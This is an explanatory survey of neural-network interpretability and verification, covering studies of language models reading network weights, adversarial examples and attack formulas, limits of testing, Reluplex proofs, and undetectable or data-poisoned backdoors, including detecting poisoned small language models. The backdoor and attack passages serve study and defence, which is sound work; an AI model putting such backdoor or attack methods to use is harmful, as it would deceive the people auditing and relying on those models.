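Researchers can also train networks to have readable weights from the start. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight had to be zero. Each unit then had only a few connections, so the team could trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. Such a network needs far more computation to perform as well as an ordinary one, and understanding it doesn't explain the networks that people already use.

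### Giving the numbers to a language model

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asked why researchers should not train a model to turn weights into explanations, if the weights and architecture fully determine what a network does, and noted that most earlier work had predicted only training settings or accuracy. More recently, language models called Weight Oracles have been specially trained to read raw weights. They leave the steps that involve no weights to ordinary code, and can simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases. But anyone with the weights could get the same outputs by running the transformer, so simulation alone does not explain how it works.

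On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that a general-purpose model could read weights without any such training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to describe what the networks did, repair them or write new ones. What Astra was allowed to do differed a good deal across the eight experiments. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) explains these differences, and the main experiments are described below.

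| Task | Parameters | Could Astra use Python? | Could it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four networks play | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shapes that three networks draw | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | No | No | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Find the copying heads of three language models | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
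| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 attempts |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | 50 batches | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Astra identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs once it could see attention patterns on texts it chose, but Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

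Honnibal objects that only the tests on small networks involved reading raw numbers. For the language models, Astra wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would.

### How much of the reading is in the first layer

Naming a game from 17,253 numbers was easier than it sounds, because each first-layer weight belonged to one square of the game's board and the prompt labelled the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to draw the size of these weights as a heatmap. In the network for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the large weights for the player lie in a row along the bottom, and a person could guess the game from that. AlexNet's first-layer filters were also readable because every weight belonged to a known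 place in the input.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a three-day replication at the Alan Turing Institute, supports this reading. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance once the weights had been shuffled within each matrix, so the models were using the weights. When the team designed three new games and trained networks on them, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action did what. Someone would need to know this to predict the network's next move.

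In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) used networks that played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of from a board. These bytes have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 14 of 20 attempts, and its correct answers covered three of the four games. However, there are published lists of what each byte stores in each game, and Kundu found that these mattered. Claude's answers about training data mostly followed what was likely in general. It said "English" in all 15 runs with character-predicting models, which had learned from Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English. But it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't guessing about everything.

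The size of a network also affects how well language models can read its weights. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) reports that Liu and Yang found that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Oksanen's own test used a trained network of 253 parameters that steers a tractor. Astra and a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable stated the steering laws they found in the weights, and these matched Oksanen's measurements. The models thus predicted a trained network's behavior from its weights, but Nielsen's network for handwritten digits is almost a hundred times larger.

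Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, looked more closely at how Claude Opus 5.5 arrives at its answers. Ahmed trained convolutional networks of about 125,000 parameters on five image datasets and pasted all their weights into Claude's prompt, without the dataset or class names. Claude recognized with 90% confidence that a network had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. It had found a real pattern in the output weights that separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. In CIFAR-10's usual order, those four are the vehicles and the other six are animals.

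Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles became 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found from the weights that these four belonged together, but it named the classes from memory, in their usual order. For example, it took output 2 to be birds, when it now stood for airplanes. All of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

Claude also mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. It said a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on photographs of animals, and it gave the label "frog" to an output whose main feature responded most to trees. When Ahmed shuffled all the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence. Its local arithmetic was often good. It worked out from the running averages stored by batch normalization that one network had stopped after about three training updates.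 But Ahmed found no sign that Claude followed the computation through the middle layers, and several of its claims about them were false. Most of these results come from single runs, so the failure rates are uncertain.

The strongest evidence that language models can read weights beyond the first layer comes from copying heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier text. Astra used the weights to identify exactly the heads that copied text when Takehi and colleagues' three models were run. It did this by multiplying weight matrices, a method that human researchers had already published. Claude's list included the copying head found by measurement in all 15 of Kundu's runs.

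### Does a successful repair show understanding?

A network that drives a car had never gotten the car over a ramp. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the network's 171,664 weights and a record of one failed attempt, and Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car then backed up, jumped and reached its goal in all 1,024 test episodes. Nobody had used those episodes to make the edit, so at first sight it passes the test very well.

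But someone can repair a network without understanding it, by replacing it with a new controller. Oksanen reports that another study found Astra doing roughly this with trained game-playing networks, while Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. Kundu had Claude repair two failing networks in one reply each. One had to drive a car up a hill and went from 0% to 100% success, and the other had to land a spacecraft and went from 0% to 85.6%. Both edited networks implemented textbook controllers. The edits show that Claude knew what the weights should do, but they are much weaker evidence that it understood the original weights.

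The improvement at mathematics has a similar problem. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Astra found a direction in the activations associated with this looping and edited 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) to reduce it. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. The edit let the model finish more answers but added no mathematical ability. When the researchers tried the same kind of edit on a model that seldom loops, they got almost no improvement.

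*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes activations along a fixed direction. Astra found the direction by comparing short synthetic texts with and without repetition, so the direction came from the network's activations rather than its weights.

In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the same model's score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% with an unrelated edit, which made the model's choice of words more random and changed how likely it was to write "Wait" or to end its reasoning. Because both edits produced similar gains, a gain does not confirm a particular explanation of why the model was looping.

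Repairs also become harder as networks grow. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for these skills, reports that language models can write working controllers from scratch but still lack the precision to fix faults or compress large language models without seriously damaging them elsewhere.

### Written networks and trained ones

The most complete explanation in this line of work is of a network that was not trained. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write weights from scratch for a network that plays Breakout, and the network scored 517 points. A network trained by trial and error for 500 million steps scored 25, although Goworek and colleagues suspect this was a weak baseline.

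Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra's network to Claude and to a fresh copy of Astra, and asked each to translate the weights into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network has no connections to the bricks. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

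This account perfectly predicts what the network does on new inputs. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and those into the second layer are so large that its units act as switches. A trained network of the same shape uses nearly all its weights, which typically have a magnitude of about 0.08. Astra's network is more like the six-input symmetry network of 1986 than anything gradient descent normally produces on a large task. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes such networks as programs in network form and reports that a single ordinary training update destroyed most of their success.

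Tasks without a known program are harder for this approach. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the network scored 50%. Choosing the digit whose average image best matched each input scored 82%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 97%.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on 1,461 problems with small networks. Astra could write and run its own analysis programs and could run a network up to 50 times, but was not allowed to train anything. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, such as finding the largest output that a six-layer ReLU network can produce for inputs in a given range.

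In another 742 problems, the grade depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra never saw, such as new photographs of pets. Astra passed 514 of these, or 69%. When the task was to report a property of a network, it passed all 40 problems where the answer depended only on the weights, and 65 of the 126 where it depended on unseen data. When the task was a repair, it passed all 59 problems of the first kind and 25 of the 79 of the second. Nearly all the failures involved trained weights.

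The difference arises partly because the weights don't contain all the information needed. They determine the output for every possible input, but not which photographs people will take, so nobody could solve all these problems from the weights alone. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if a permitted method could solve the problem. Some of Astra's failures came from treating a nonlinear network as if it were linear, the shortcut that makes opposite edge filters seem to cancel. Others came from assuming that networks with similar weights behave alike. Its successor, Astra 6.2, did much better on a set of 30 hard problems, so these figures may soon be out of date.

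A related problem for auditors is identifying a model that someone has poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text, without letting it run code. It picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by extra training afterwards in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

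## Why passing tests is not enough

Someone who can't read a network's weights can still run the network on many inputs and check its answers. Most people judge networks this way, and AlexNet's reputation came from its error rate on photographs outside its training set. Such a test gives a good estimate of how often a network fails on similar inputs. But in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a network can classify a photograph correctly and fail on another that looks identical to it.

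### The smallest change that gives a wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues asked how little they had to change an image to get a particular wrong label. Write x for the image, f(x) for the network's label, l for the chosen wrong label and r for the change. The problem is to

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

with every pixel value of x + r still between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they looked for the image that minimizes

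c‖r‖ + cost(x + r, l)

where the cost is low when the network favours label l, and c sets the penalty for large changes. The method resembles activation maximization, but it starts from a real image and stays close to it.

They tried this on several networks for handwritten digits, on AlexNet, and on Le and colleagues' network trained on YouTube frames, to which they had added a car classifier. They succeeded with every image. The altered images are called adversarial examples. AlexNet labelled a whole set of them "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the original photographs. Across 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

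Random changes to an image do much less damage than changes chosen to fool a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, which is the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Someone who tested only with random noise would have concluded that these networks were very robust.

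Adversarial examples can also transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered the test images until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The failures therefore don't depend only on one network's particular weights, and an attacker may be able to fool a network without access to its weights.

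### Many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, too rare for a test set to contain but close to almost every image in it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which starts with a single weighted sum. If η is the change to the input, then

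w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The sum rises most if each pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and each pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε. Every pixel then pushes the sum the same way, and it rises by

ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight.

If a unit has 784 inputs and its weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by only √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14. The chosen change therefore has 28 times the effect of a random one of the same size. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the ratio is 388, so an attacker can use smaller changes on larger images.

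Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates 3s from 7s with one weighted sum. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much. For deep networks they replaced the weights with the slopes of the cost:

η = ε · sign(∂C/∂x)

One step of this kind made a deep digit network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

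The same idea could explain transfer. If two networks learn roughly the same weighted sum, a change to the input that causes an error in one will tend to cause an error in the other. When a deep network and a classifier with no hidden layer both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on both original and altered images, a method called adversarial training. Its error rate on altered digits was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without this training. Its first-layer weights also became more localized and easier to interpret, so some of the noise in ordinary weights may come from the same sensitivity to tiny changes.

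Later measurements count against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so it divides the space of images into linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to the next. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas the strictest reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation would put both images in the same piece. The slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were also more linear than ordinary ones, though one would expect them to be less linear if too much linearity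 were the problem.

A weaker form of the idea holds for untrained networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that in large fully connected networks with random weights, a relatively tiny step along the gradient almost always flips the sign of the output. Their proof requires the network to be roughly linear only in that direction. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without training, but Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that trained networks are not even roughly linear in that direction.

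### Real features that people do not notice

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, networks are sensitive to tiny changes because tiny patterns really do help to classify photographs. Take two classes, with y = 1 for one and y = −1 for the other, and a feature f(x) with an average of zero. The feature is useful if, on average over the data,

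y·f(x) > 0

A feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. A fragile feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, much as it rewards using texture instead of shape.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then used that label for training. To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes, such as a normal-looking dog labelled "truck". A new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs with correct labels, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

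In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labeled "cat", a network that learned only from what people can see would call every dog a cat and get every test image wrong. The network still got 43.7% right, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary cat photographs, and the network must have learned them.

This is strong evidence that fragile features exist. It also explains transfer well, since networks that learn from similar photographs will find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on fragile features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They add that methods that make visualizations look more natural hide features the network uses.

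But Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features cause every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not transfer to other networks and are useless for training them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights.

Superposition could produce such blind spots. In the earlier example, two units represented cats, cars and lamps as three directions 120° apart. If an image contains a cat, the cat detector's total is 1. If an attacker then adds faint traces of a car and a lamp, each with a strength of 0.5, each trace lowers the total by 0.25, so it falls to 0.5 although the cat has not changed. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that such interference stays small in natural images because few features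 are present at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that never occur naturally.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports this most clearly in toy models, where reducing superposition made the models more robust and making them more robust reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, it showed only the effect of robustness on superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links the two explanations by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same number of units.

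Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the problem geometrically. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The images that an ordinary network calls "cat" with more than 90% confidence vary along about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of a class vary along about 10 by the same measure. Images that the network confidently calls cats therefore fill almost the whole space, and some of them lie close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, the confidently classified images varied along fewer directions in the more robust networks. These explanations are compatible, but none lets anyone look at a network's weights and list the inputs on which it will fail.

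### How robust networks are in 2026

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attack program may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. The most robust of the 186 networks compared in Bunzel (2026), *VanillaBench*, classifies 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Attacks within this limit therefore change the network's answer from right to wrong on nearly a fifth of the test images.

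Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these than ordinary networks with the same architecture. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a better attack might succeed where the current ones fail.

A network can resist small pixel changes and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of four highly robust ImageNet networks disagreed. For instance, one network labeled an image a lion and the other labeled it a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other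 participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

The first result is less bad than it sounds, because the average had to be 50%. The two networks gave opposite answers on each image, so exactly one of them matched any given person. The result does show that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

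Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that subtly altered images still mislead commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They call the problem "largely unsolved".

### What follows for testing

Adversarial examples support a more general argument about networks that nobody can read:

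1. A test covers only a sample of the inputs a network could receive.
2. A network can be right on the whole sample and wrong on inputs between or beyond those in it.
3. Nobody can read from the weights where those inputs are.
4. Therefore, passing a test does not show that the network will behave as intended on the inputs that nobody tried.

Nobody could test every input, even for a small network. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image could only be black or white, there would still be about 10^236 possible images, and the MNIST test set has 10,000. But if a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen images, its error rate on images from the same source is very probably below 0.03%. That may be good enough for sorting post. At that rate, though, a system that handles a million inputs a day could still fail 300 times a day, and the estimate doesn't apply to inputs from another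 source or inputs that an attacker has picked.

Failures between test points also occur without an attacker. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When they sampled points along a line of possible distances to an oncoming aircraft, the network advised a weak left turn at every sampled point in one stretch. The exact calculation showed that it advised a strong left turn in part of that stretch. They also found a large region behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. More samples might have revealed both, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

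A network's weights determine all its failures, although nobody can read the failures directly from them. A tester who has the weights can calculate slopes and use them to search for adversarial examples much faster than by guessing. But each search starts from a particular image and can miss failures, so an unsuccessful search does not show that there are none.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated a guarantee from AlexNet's weights. For each of its eight layers, they found a limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. A small limit would have ruled out adversarial examples, but one this large rules out almost nothing and does not indicate where a failure might be. Better methods, explained in the next section, can prove that some networks are robust around particular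 inputs.

### Isn't ordinary software only tested too?

Most software has no proof of correctness either, yet aircraft and banks depend on it. Like a neural network, a program can have far more possible inputs than anyone could test. If testing is enough for a banking program, it may seem unfair to demand more of a network.

Programmers usually don't rely on tests alone, because they can also read the code. Suppose a dishonest programmer adds a rule to a loan program that approves any application whose amount ends in 7319. Testing the program on a thousand random applications would miss the rule about 90% of the time. A reviewer reading the code could find the rule on a single line and would then know what the program does with every such amount, including those nobody tested.

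Reading code also helps people choose better tests. A tester who sees in the code that a program treats incomes above and below 50,000 differently can try 49,999, 50,000 and 50,001. When a test fails, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible, work out which other inputs they affect and check that a correction doesn't break something else. When a network misclassifies a photograph, its developers can add similar photographs to the training set and train it again, but that changes many weights, and they have to rerun all the tests to find out what else has changed.

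Code reviewers overlook mistakes, and large programs often contain parts that no current employee understands. A small, simple network may be easier to check than badly written code, as the six-input symmetry network was. But people write code for a purpose, usually in named parts with separate jobs, so a reviewer can compare what each part does with what it is supposed to do. A list of 60 million weights has no such parts marked in it. The nearest equivalent to code review for a trained network is the work on circuits, which took months for ten units of GoogLeNet.

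### Hidden faults that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses a loan program as its main example. A bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on past applications, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a fault that no efficient test will detect. Anyone who holds a secret key can then change an application very slightly and get whichever answer they want.

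The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, namely that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Efficient here means that the running time does not grow too fast (technically, no faster than a polynomial) as the problem gets larger. How widely the result applies depends on what the examiner has access to:

- If the examiner can run the network but not look inside it, the result applies to any network. Without the key, the examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the faulty network and the original give different answers.
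- If the examiner has the architecture, all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple kinds of learner. One of them is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random features. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The result for an examiner with full access limits interpretation as well as testing, because no efficient method of reading the weights could distinguish such a network from an honest one. It also limits what robustness tests can show, because a network could look exactly like a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. But the proof for full access does not cover deep networks such as AlexNet, in which training adjusts every layer. Neither proof suggests that ordinary training produces such faults by itself.

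Goldwasser and colleagues also considered what a bank could do about a fault that it cannot detect. Training the network a little more might not help, because some of these faults survive it. The bank could add random noise to each application before the network sees it, but that works reliably only if the bank knows how large the secret changes can be. It could also demand proof that the company trained the network correctly and that the random numbers it used were random. This takes much more computation, and it is harder to arrange if the bank also relies on the company's expertise. In later work, Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that a user can sometimes remove a hidden fault without detecting it, for example when the correct answers are close to a simple function of the inputs.

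Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered the related case of attackers who can only poison the training data by attaching chosen labels to some of the examples. The network has to learn from those labels which inputs should trigger the fault, so an examiner with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either.

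Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with this. When the rule depended on a simple secret, the attacker's success and the examiner's success rose together, and when it was too hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The proof does not apply to the faults described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random numbers, or to faults that an attacker writes directly into the weights. It also assumes that the examiner already has examples of inputs that set off the fault, and an attacker can make such inputs very rare.

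## Proving properties of trained networks

A proof can cover every input in a range, unlike a test. Computer scientists have written such proofs for ordinary software. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wanted similar guarantees for AI. They separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verified system meets its stated requirement, but that requirement may be a bad one. For large systems, they hoped engineers could prove properties of each component and combine the results according to how the components connect.

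They expected learning to make this harder. Engineers often use learning because they don't know in advance what a system will encounter, and the existing theory needed impractically large samples to guarantee anything useful about what a system had learned. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer version of this agenda published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, adds that formal verification may be "prohibitively expensive" for the teams closest to building superintelligence when they need it. In that case, good engineering standards might do more for safety than proofs.

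Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, called deep networks "opaque to human engineers" and wrote that code review, modular design and proofs by hand cannot be applied to them. Yet that same year they used a program to prove properties of networks that nobody could interpret.

### What a proof needs to know

A proof needs the value of every weight and bias, but not their meaning. Take the 3 × 3 edge filter from the first section, which adds up the right-hand column of a patch, subtracts the left-hand column and has a bias of −1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the right-hand column adds up to at most 3 and the left-hand column to at least 0. The output is therefore at most 2 for any image, and a program could prove this without any information about edges.

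Opacity still makes proofs harder. An engineer who doesn't know what a network's units do can state requirements only about its inputs and outputs. They can't require, for example, that the braking unit be active whenever the pedestrian unit is. They also can't divide the network into components with separate jobs and prove something about each, as Russell and colleagues hoped to do. A proof can use facts about how the network works to cover many inputs at once only if a program finds those facts by calculation.

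### A correct bound that proves almost nothing

Some proofs are easy even for large networks, but the results may be useless. One example is the limit that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, which was too large to rule out adversarial examples. Suppose a change r to a layer's input passes through the weights W. The change that comes out satisfies

‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖r‖

where ‖W‖, the operator norm, is the most that W can stretch any change. The bias has no effect here, because it adds the same number with or without the change. The ReLU can't increase the difference either, since setting negative values to zero never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying the limits for the eight layers gives

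2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

which leaves out AlexNet's normalization layers.

If one pixel value changes by a single brightness level out of 256, or about 0.004, this limit allows the outputs to move by about 3,100. That is far more than the usual difference between the scores of two classes, so the calculation neither proves nor rules out that such a change can alter the label.

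The limit is so large because it assumes that every layer stretches a change as much as it can. For example, suppose one layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer can stretch a change by a factor of 10, so multiplying the factors gives a limit of 100. But together the two layers leave positive numbers unchanged, and the true limit is 1. A better method has to account for how the layers act together.

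### Splitting a network into cases

For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network only computes weighted sums. Linear programming, a standard technique for systems of linear equations and inequalities, can then quickly determine whether any input in the chosen range breaks a linear requirement. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

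Here is a network with two units that is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, so adding the two limits gives 2, which isn't good enough. Going through the four combinations gives a better answer:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
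|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Above 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| Off | On | Below 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 |
| On | On | None | – |

The output never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds. Adding the separate limits failed because it treated x as 1 for one unit and −1 for the other.

A program doesn't have to try all four combinations. If it assumes the first unit is on, then x is positive, so −x is negative and the second unit must be off.

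The solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced puts off such assumptions for as long as possible. At first it treats each unit's total and output as separate numbers that may disagree, and then it repairs the disagreements. Their own example uses the same two-unit network, and the question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. The solver starts with every number at 0. The network's output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
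2. The output is the sum of the two units' outputs, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's total is still 0, which doesn't match an output of 0.5, so it raises the total to 0.5.
4. The total equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's total becomes −0.5, which matches its output of 0.

All the values are now consistent, and the solver has found an input without splitting the problem into cases. To prove a requirement, the solver searches in the same way for an input that violates the requirement. If it rules out every possibility, the requirement holds.

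Reluplex splits on a unit only after trying to repair it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each total. Katz and colleagues found that once it had split on about 10% of the units, these ranges often determined the states of all the others.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. An earlier version stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total.

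Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

The researchers checked ten requirements, including these:

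| Requirement | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set level if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Advise "strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
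| Never advise a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |

The violation was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Engineers had already seen this disagreement in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The proofs are more impressive, because each covers a whole region of distances, angles and speeds. But they aren't quite mathematical proofs, because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. The researchers tried to keep the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

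On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the region it covers. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Larger regions take longer because they leave more units that could be either on or off. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, the same team also tried to prove that a small change has only a small effect anywhere in a large range of inputs. That proof requires comparing two copies of the network, and Reluplex could complete it only for networks with a few dozen units.

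### Why no solver is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that this kind of problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a possible solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Their argument turns a well-known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that every condition holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network can check this condition by computing

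1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The network adds up the results for all n conditions. Anyone who can determine whether its output can reach n has solved the puzzle.

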